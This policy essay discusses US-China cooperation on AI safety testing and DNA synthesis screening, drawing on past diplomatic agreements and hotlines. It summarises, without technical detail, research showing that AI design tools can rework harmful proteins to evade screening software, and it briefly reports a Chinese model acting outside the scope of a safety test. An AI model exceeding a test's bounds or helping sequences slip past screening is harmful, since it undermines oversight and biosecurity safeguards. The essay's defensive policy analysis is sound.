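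The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is still the clearest example of shared practice among American and Chinese suppliers of synthetic DNA. American companies lead it, but the large Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke Biotech are members and say they follow its screening standards. Members share rules on what counts as a match, when to call in an expert and what to record, so that a customer refused by one company can't simply try the next. An international standard from 2024, ISO 20688-2, also covers screening, though no country has to adopt it.

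The survey's finding about foreign orders is partly encouraging, because it means some Chinese suppliers already know how to screen more strictly. But they apply weaker checks to customers inside China, and if one of those customers caused an outbreak, people in China would probably suffer first.

The finding also casts doubt on a popular American argument that US rules can reduce the risk from DNA orders worldwide. Americans buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business will have to meet American rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that those rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But the estimate depends on suppliers screening all their customers in the same way, and a Chinese company could comply by screening its American orders carefully while screening its domestic orders loosely.

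### When AI redesigns a protein

AI can make it harder for screening software to recognise dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI design tools could rework harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

They warned the makers of the software before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in a company's product. The makers then updated their tools, which caught far more of the redesigned sequences, but not all. Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated tools still differed from one another in later tests.

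The team's data would help people improve screening software but could also help people evade it, so the team published the general findings and left the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. IBBIS checks who an applicant is and why they want the data, and applies the most scrutiny to requests for the most hazardous parts.

This kind of managed access could work between rivals. A Chinese company that makes screening software has a good reason to want the data, and it can apply to IBBIS, a Swiss organisation, instead of an American company or government office. The arrangement would be more convincing if Chinese experts helped judge the applications. American export rules might still apply to some of the material, and IBBIS can't take data back from someone who turns out to be dishonest.

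AI testers could learn from how the team handled its discovery. If CAISI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a new model was unusually good at redesigning proteins, it could warn the makers of screening software before the developer released the model. The two governments wouldn't have to exchange the test itself.

### What biosecurity experts have already agreed

American and Chinese biosecurity experts have worked together for years. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University have held unofficial discussions. Their best-known product is the 2021 Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, which they drew up with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. Under the ten principles, scientists and their institutions should, among other things, obey the law, think about misuse before starting a project, train their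 staff and take care over what they publish.

The guidelines are voluntary, and none of the ten principles is about AI. A university can copy them into its own code of conduct, but nobody checks whether its scientists follow them, and a person who intends harm will ignore them. They are more useful for well-meaning scientists who haven't thought about how others might use their results.

AI entered the Tianjin group's work later, through DNA screening. In *基因合成筛查的机制及应用*, published in September 2025, 王, 孙 and 张 (2025) describe screening as a way of controlling risk that combines gene synthesis with AI. They imagine a single digital platform that connects regulators, DNA makers, equipment manufacturers and users and monitors sales in real time. Such a platform would go further than the American policy, which leaves each supplier to run its own checks.

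AI has a larger part in a second series of talks, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) runs with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). NTI says the two organisations brought experts together in Beijing in November 2025, after an earlier online meeting. Three months later they published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026).

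The statement contains seven requests to the international community. The two most closely related to the AI talks are for joint assessments of biological risks, including risks from AI, and for technical guardrails on tools that combine AI and biology. The two organisations also want governments to require screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's "domestic laws and practices". Another request concerns mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules), which they say nobody should ever create.

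The request for mandatory screening is unusually specific for a US-China text. The statement calls on governments to require companies to screen, while the Tianjin guidelines ask scientists to behave well. But it gives no deadline, minimum sequence length or penalty. It probably didn't cause the American policy that followed nine months later, because Trump had ordered a stronger screening policy in May 2025. A Chinese screening rule would be a better sign of influence, but China has yet to issue one.

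### Protection or export control?

Both countries would gain from shared rules on vetting customers, because an outbreak that began in one could soon reach the other. Suppliers could discuss their vetting with little commercial risk, since explaining how they confirm a customer's address wouldn't help a foreign competitor make better DNA. Neither military would lose anything, since a government with its own laboratories doesn't need to order from a company. Both governments also already have duties in this area. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, points out that the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 oblige countries to prevent the misuse of biological agents, though most countries have no explicit rule on DNA orders.

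The experts in Kimmel's survey rated biosecurity controls on AI models among the most promising topics for official talks. But a Chinese official could object that vetting customers is a disguised export control. The two can look alike in practice, because American suppliers commonly check customers against trade blacklists and may refuse a Chinese university on such a list even if its project is harmless.

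Some American supporters of screening strengthen this suspicion by presenting it as a way to win markets. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says that companies that meet American standards will gain a competitive advantage, while the rest will lose access to the largest market. Mehta and Hopkins propose tax incentives and export credits for American companies that sell screening services, although nearly all firms in that business are already American. In August 2026 two senators, one from each party, introduced a bill on biotechnology investment. The quoted phrase in the title of Bergeson (2026), *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent "Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China"*, is how the bill's supporters describe it.

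Van der Kley writes in *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools* that Chinese experts already worry about relying on foreign tools. 王 and colleagues connect DNA screening with export control and data security, and want China to build its own system quickly. Their reasons are practical as well as political. A DNA order can reveal a drug or enzyme that a company hasn't yet patented, so few Chinese companies would want an American firm to read all their orders.

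China's draft export controls of October 2026 give Americans similar grounds for suspicion because they combine a safety measure with industrial policy. According to *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* (Liu, 2026), they would block foreign companies from acquiring certain Chinese technology for cell and gene therapy and for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Keeping gain-of-function technology from a careless buyer would make everyone safer, but the same controls would also keep technology for cancer therapies from China's competitors.

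The Chinese objection is strong against any plan in which Washington certifies Chinese suppliers or American firms read those suppliers' orders, but much weaker if each country screens its own suppliers' orders to a common standard. ISO 20688-2 could provide part of that standard. IBBIS also offers screening software called the Common Mechanism, which experts from four continents helped develop. IBBIS is based in Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system.

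Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that competition between the two countries has led people to neglect the danger that open-weight models could speed up work on biological weapons. Someone who has downloaded a model still has to buy DNA, equipment or laboratory time, and suppliers can vet them at that point. Both countries will depend more on these suppliers as open-weight models become more capable.

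Screening by suppliers can't prevent all misuse, however. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch, and she calls screening only one tool among many. She would spend more on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations that would help in a pandemic whatever its cause. The United States and China could cooperate on these preparations too, with less argument over who may buy what.

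### A joint first step

The two countries could begin with a one-year trial among volunteer suppliers, perhaps ten from each. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and CACDA could organise it, since both have already called for mandatory screening. The trial wouldn't need a treaty or a new law, but both governments should approve it publicly so that suppliers can take part without fear of trouble later.

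The first part would test screening software. Since August 2025, NIST has offered DNA suppliers a monthly test of 1,000 sequences. Of these, 200 should be flagged, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. Suppliers label each sequence and get a score, and NIST receives the results without company names. It distributes the test through partners that include IBBIS and SecureDNA, both in Switzerland. For a joint trial, IBBIS could run a similar test and keep the results itself, so that neither government would learn which of the other's suppliers had done badly.

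Suppose a company flags 180 of the 200 dangerous sequences (90%) and 10 of the 200 harmless ones (5%). The false alarm rate matters as well as the detection rate, because false alarms use up the experts' time.

The second part would test customer checks. The organisers would invent 30 customer files, all with harmless orders, and each supplier would say whether it would accept the order, refuse it or ask for more information. One file might describe a new company with no website, another a student who wants home delivery, and a third a respected university whose order comes from a private email address. The suppliers could then compare their reasons. The results would also show whether the American suppliers had refused every customer with a Chinese address, or the Chinese suppliers had accepted every customer from a famous university.

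The participants would also agree on a few common rules for the year:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more;
- treat domestic and foreign customers alike;
- keep records for eight years, as the new American policy requires;
- name one person who can answer a foreign supplier's questions about a suspicious order.

The last rule will be the hardest to follow. Mehta and Hopkins observe that mistrust between the two countries can keep suppliers from warning each other about suspicious customers, even though these warnings are often essential for spotting someone who tries several companies. Privacy laws may also limit such warnings. For the first six months, the contacts could exchange only the number of refusals and the general reasons for them. They could discuss names later if lawyers on both sides agreed on what a supplier may disclose and how the other side must protect it.

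AI testers should attend from the beginning, even if they mostly listen. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each send someone who tests models for biological risks. They would agree on when a test result should lead to a warning for screening companies in their own country, and what that warning should leave out. A short report on the trial could then go to the official AI dialogue, so that the trade negotiators would have a concrete biosecurity project to discuss without having to judge the science.

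The organisers would have to exclude trade blacklists, human genetic data and China's policy on open-weight models, because any of these would turn a technical trial into a negotiation. They should also pay suppliers for their staff's time. The Chinese companies in the Tianjin survey were already worried about the cost of mandatory screening, and the organisers would learn little about lax suppliers from a trial that attracted only the richest ones.

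## What the dialogues have produced, compared with earlier US-China agreements

Most of the dialogues have produced texts, including a joint statement by the biosecurity experts. There is no public evidence that an American and a Chinese team exchanged a method for testing AI models in any of the dialogues.

| Dialogue | Participants | Subjects | Testing methods exchanged | Written result | Follow-up |
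|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks, Geneva, 2024 | Diplomats, security officials, Chinese technology agencies | AI risks, misuse, chip controls | None reported | Two separate readouts | No second round |
| Government talks, 2026 | Treasury and trade officials, the two leaders | Misuse, incidents, human control | None reported, though Bessent expected an exchange | Two nearly identical announcements | November session unconfirmed |
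| Brookings-Tsinghua, since 2019 | Former officials, security experts | Military AI, terminology | None reported | Two glossaries | 14 rounds by June 2026 |
| Company meetings, Geneva, 2023 | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; experts from Chinese state institutions | AI risks, safety research | None reported | None | None reported after the second meeting |
| IDAIS, since 2023 | Leading scientists, a few company staff | Red lines, verification, misuse | Proposals only | Five joint statements | Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework drew on them |
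| Singapore Consensus, since 2025 | Researchers from 13 countries, including developers' staff | Research priorities | General advice, in public | Research agenda | Second edition in 2026 |
| NTI and CACDA, since 2025 | Biosecurity experts | AI and biology, DNA screening | None reported | Joint statement | No Chinese screening rule yet |

Some of these meetings were confidential, so participants may have compared methods without saying so publicly. But in the international testing network's exercises, and when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the testers worked directly with their counterparts, and their superiors had agreed to publish the results. No US-China dialogue has yet done both.

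### Why the results differ

The official talks of September 2026 moved quickly because the negotiators had government authority. Bessent disclosed the American proposal for an incident channel on 20 September, and both governments had announced it within a week. IDAIS has worked on red lines in much more detail since 2023, but neither government has adopted them.

Officials also seem to have negotiated the wording closely. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's text and an English one from China's State Council, which match almost word for word apart from "SI" and "AI". Both texts keep the dialogue and the incident channel separate, so the apparent disagreement over the channel's purpose came from the Associated Press's shorter paraphrase. Neither text mentions testing.

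The officials with this authority had little technical skill. Logogram suggests that diplomats and technical agencies run the incident channel together, with the State Department paired with CAISI and China's foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration. That would help, but the Cyberspace Administration mainly tests chatbots for forbidden content, so the Chinese team would also need someone from a laboratory that tests for hacking or biological risks.

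Secrecy makes the results harder to judge. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), a Chinese expert observes that Beijing seems to prefer bilateral channels for substantive exchanges and multilateral meetings for publicity. If so, Chinese testers might say more in a private meeting with CAISI than at a conference in Singapore, but outsiders would be less likely to hear about it. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue omits the testing work Bessent described. Beijing may not have agreed to discuss testing, or it may not have wanted to publicize the discussions.

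The official talks also depend heavily on how well the two presidents get on. The present talks grew out of Trump's meetings with Xi. The earlier Geneva channel did not survive a change of US president, although the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has continued through two. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think new curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain the relationship.

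### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies. According to Burke's *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021), no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for profit and hacking for national security. The two governments also agreed to answer requests for help with cybercrime investigations and to set up two working groups and a hotline, according to CFR, an American think tank.

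The main evidence on whether China kept the promise comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and counts 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations.

Chinese hacking fell sharply, but most of the decline seems to have come before the 2015 US-China cyber agreement. CFR reported a year after the agreement that FireEye's count of operations had dropped from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. A FireEye article in The Cipher Brief puts the count at just over 30 in early 2015 and about two dozen around the time of the agreement. If these counts are comparable, about 36 of the roughly 50-operation decline came before Obama and Xi announced the agreement.

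FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, soon after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. It attributed the decline to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, and considered the agreement only one event among many. Activity dipped again just before Xi's 2015 visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

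A more favourable account in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, stresses the rapid drop after the agreement and argues that private companies' data encouraged the two governments to comply by giving them outside evidence of progress. However, the Lawfare, CFR and Cipher Brief articles all rely on FireEye's figures. A US assistant attorney general confirmed the findings, but FireEye's view depended on which companies were its customers, and hackers who had become stealthier would have appeared to have stopped. Even so, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

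In June 2016, a senior American official was not ready to say that China was fully complying, according to Fortune (2016). The official said that follow-up talks had gone well and that China had sent senior leaders even after the US homeland security secretary pulled out.

The improvement didn't last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese intrusions into American companies' networks were burdening US commerce (Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade*). By November the office reported that the theft had grown in "frequency and sophistication", according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. These findings supported the case for tariffs, so the office had a reason to emphasize the worst evidence. Most likely, commercial hacking did fall for a year or two, and the promise contributed but wasn't the main cause.

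Burke offers several reasons for the failure. China may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or Xi may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. Xi and Obama also never defined the line between commercial and security hacking, so Chinese officials could have regarded the theft of a technology with military uses as a security matter. FireEye had the same difficulty classifying the theft of navigation technology, which could have served either purpose.

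An exchange on AI testing has a similar boundary problem, because safety testing can look like distillation. The two governments would have to agree in advance on how testers identify themselves and what they may keep.

The 2015 case also shows the value of evidence from outside government, because FireEye could count break-ins without asking either side. Outsiders can't count the testing methods that delegates exchange in closed meetings, but they could partly check warnings about incidents, since victims and security companies will detect some AI attacks themselves. If the governments published how many warnings they gave each year, without details, anyone could see whether the number was suspiciously low.

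Within two months of the agreement, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had adopted almost the same wording as one part of it. A short US-China format for reporting test results could spread in the same way, although American officials who oppose global governance of AI might not welcome that.

### The talks China suspended in 2022

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Kimmel recounts that China responded by suspending talks with the United States on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Climate change threatens both countries whatever happens in Taiwan, but that common interest didn't keep the climate talks going. The AI dialogue relies on the same kind of interest.

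Godek and Elmgren recommend the two militaries' maritime talks as a model for AI because, they say, such talks have proved sustainable. But China cancelled those meetings too in 2022, and they resumed only in 2024.

Testers should therefore plan for interruptions. If two teams exchange complete documents, such as descriptions of how they check an automated grader, each can keep using what it received. A joint uplift trial is riskier, because either government could order its team to stop halfway. The teams could design the trial so that each country's half gives a usable result on its own, though that would require more participants.

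An incident channel has to work during the kind of dispute that stops other talks. The governments could agree in writing to keep it open whatever else they suspend. Logogram's researchers also want civilian agencies to run it, because they think military bodies are especially sensitive to political shocks. That may help a little, but China suspended the climate talks even though they were civilian.

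### The unanswered call of 2023

A hotline can also fail without anyone formally suspending it. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. According to Logogram, calls on a separate hotline between Washington and Beijing also went unanswered in 1999, after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an air collision near Hainan.

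The expert in *CATALINK China* says that Beijing typically favours private, direct communication when it fears escalation. Chinese officials may have ignored Austin because they didn't think the balloon would lead to a war. If so, they might be more likely to answer during an obvious AI catastrophe than during an ambiguous incident, such as a hospital's computers failing for no clear reason, even though an early answer in the ambiguous case could prevent a wrong accusation.

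The Defense Telephone Link also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow for an AI agent loose on the internet. A written message to an office with staff on duty would be better, because it would arrive even if the other side didn't want to talk. The receiving side could promise to acknowledge it within an hour without commenting on the contents.

Another weakness of the AI channel is that, under Bessent's plan, the country whose model caused an incident would send the warning. If it stayed silent, the other country might never learn of the incident, whereas Austin's staff at least knew that their call had failed. Either government could have to decide whether to send such a warning. The incidents of summer 2026 listed in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* involve American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Moonshot's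 Kimi K3, a Chinese model that acted outside the intended scope of a safety test.

### The sceptics' case

American critics of the talks argue that every month of delay matters because the United States is only four to eight months ahead, as CAISI estimates. Long negotiations preserve the status quo, which, in Kimmel's summary of the critics' view, is almost certainly what China wants in some areas. While the talks continue, American officials may hesitate to tighten chip controls or punish the copying of models, and China looks responsible while giving up very little.

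An agreement might not help, because the two sides could mean different things by the same words. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take this to mean that people can stop a dangerous system. A Chinese official might also take it to mean protecting China's technology and security from foreign threats. China could then keep a promise about safety by doing what it already does.

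The critics also expect knowledge to flow mostly from the United States to China, because American testers have more experience with dangerous capabilities and some methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities would also help developers. They can cite the 2015 agreement as a warning. CFR suggested that China might have made its promise as a tactic to avoid sanctions, and within three years the United States was again accusing China of theft.

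The talks also have sceptics in China. Kimmel mentions a recent commentary in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Such critics could cite Bessent, who said in May that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead in AI. He also wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the AI rules and "roll those out to the world", according to Lawder.

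### Which replies the record supports

Some former American officials answer that talks are worth having for what Washington can learn. Jeannette Chu, who was senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding or failing. She said Americans who stayed away would lose the chance to understand and exploit China's vulnerabilities (Chow).

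Chu's claim is plausible but hard to check, because officials who learned something useful about a rival's weaknesses wouldn't publish it. The public accounts of the Geneva meeting contain no sign that this happened. The glossaries show how Chinese experts think, but anyone can read them without attending a dialogue. Stating Chu's aim publicly may also make it harder to achieve, because Chinese testers will be more careful about what they reveal if Americans say they come to look for weaknesses to exploit.

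Kimmel, also a former diplomat, accepts many of the critics' complaints but doesn't think they make cooperation on safety hopeless. He would leave export controls to the economic talks, accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship, and work on the dangers that remain. But China's commerce ministry now places the AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultations (Global Times), so the subjects he wants to separate are handled in the same talks.

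The events of 2026 support the former officials on whether talks delay US action. Washington made its copying accusations shortly before the New York session and tightened its chip limits shortly before the Shenzhen summit, so the talks did not stop it from acting. It may still have held back other measures without disclosing them. The 2015 case supports the critics better, since the Obama administration never imposed the sanctions it was preparing.

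The critics are right that definitions are a problem. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams disagree about what "loss of control" covers, and the undefined line in the 2015 promise left room for excuses. But this is a reason to settle terms before making promises, which experts can do only by talking to each other. Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first among the functions of their proposed dialogue, which would also handle routine information, notification procedures and reviews after an incident.

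Neither side has publicly shared a testing method with the other, so the fear that sharing would help China catch up is still untested. That fear is a strong objection to sharing hacking tests but a weak one to explaining how a red team records its results. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings said cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder progress.

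### What would count as success

A good sign of progress would be testers in one country revising a test because of something their counterparts told them. For instance, a Chinese researcher might show CAISI that its automated grader misjudges certain replies in Mandarin, and CAISI might correct the grader. A dated note of the change would be sufficient evidence. Another meeting or a friendlier statement would not be enough to show progress, though testers may need both before they can do anything useful.

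NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift could become an early case of one country's input changing the other's testing, if NIST revised it in response to a Chinese comment. The closest example so far is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which used red lines that scientists from both countries had written. But the laboratory was applying a published statement, and there is no record of an American tester changing a test because of it.

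With a shared format, testers in both countries would report the same details of their test settings. The format would work if a reader could tell from the two reports alone whether a difference in scores came from the settings.

The incident channel would succeed if one side sent a warning and the other answered. Officials would first need to practice with harmless messages. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that an AI hotline could encourage the use of hotlines more generally.

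If one government sent a practice message every month and the other acknowledged all 12 in a year, the line could still have a failure rate of about one in five, because a line that fails 22% of the time would get 12 answers in a row about 5% of the time. With weekly messages, 52 answers in a row would rule out a failure rate above about 6% with 95% confidence. Even that would be weak evidence that the line would work in a crisis, since the earlier lines failed when relations were bad, not at random. One practice message answered during a dispute over Taiwan would be more convincing than months of answers in quiet times.

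If a warning were real, the receiving government would also have to act on it, such as by checking whether the same model had entered its networks. Afterwards, the two sides could announce that they had exchanged a warning and how long the answer took, without naming the model or the weakness.
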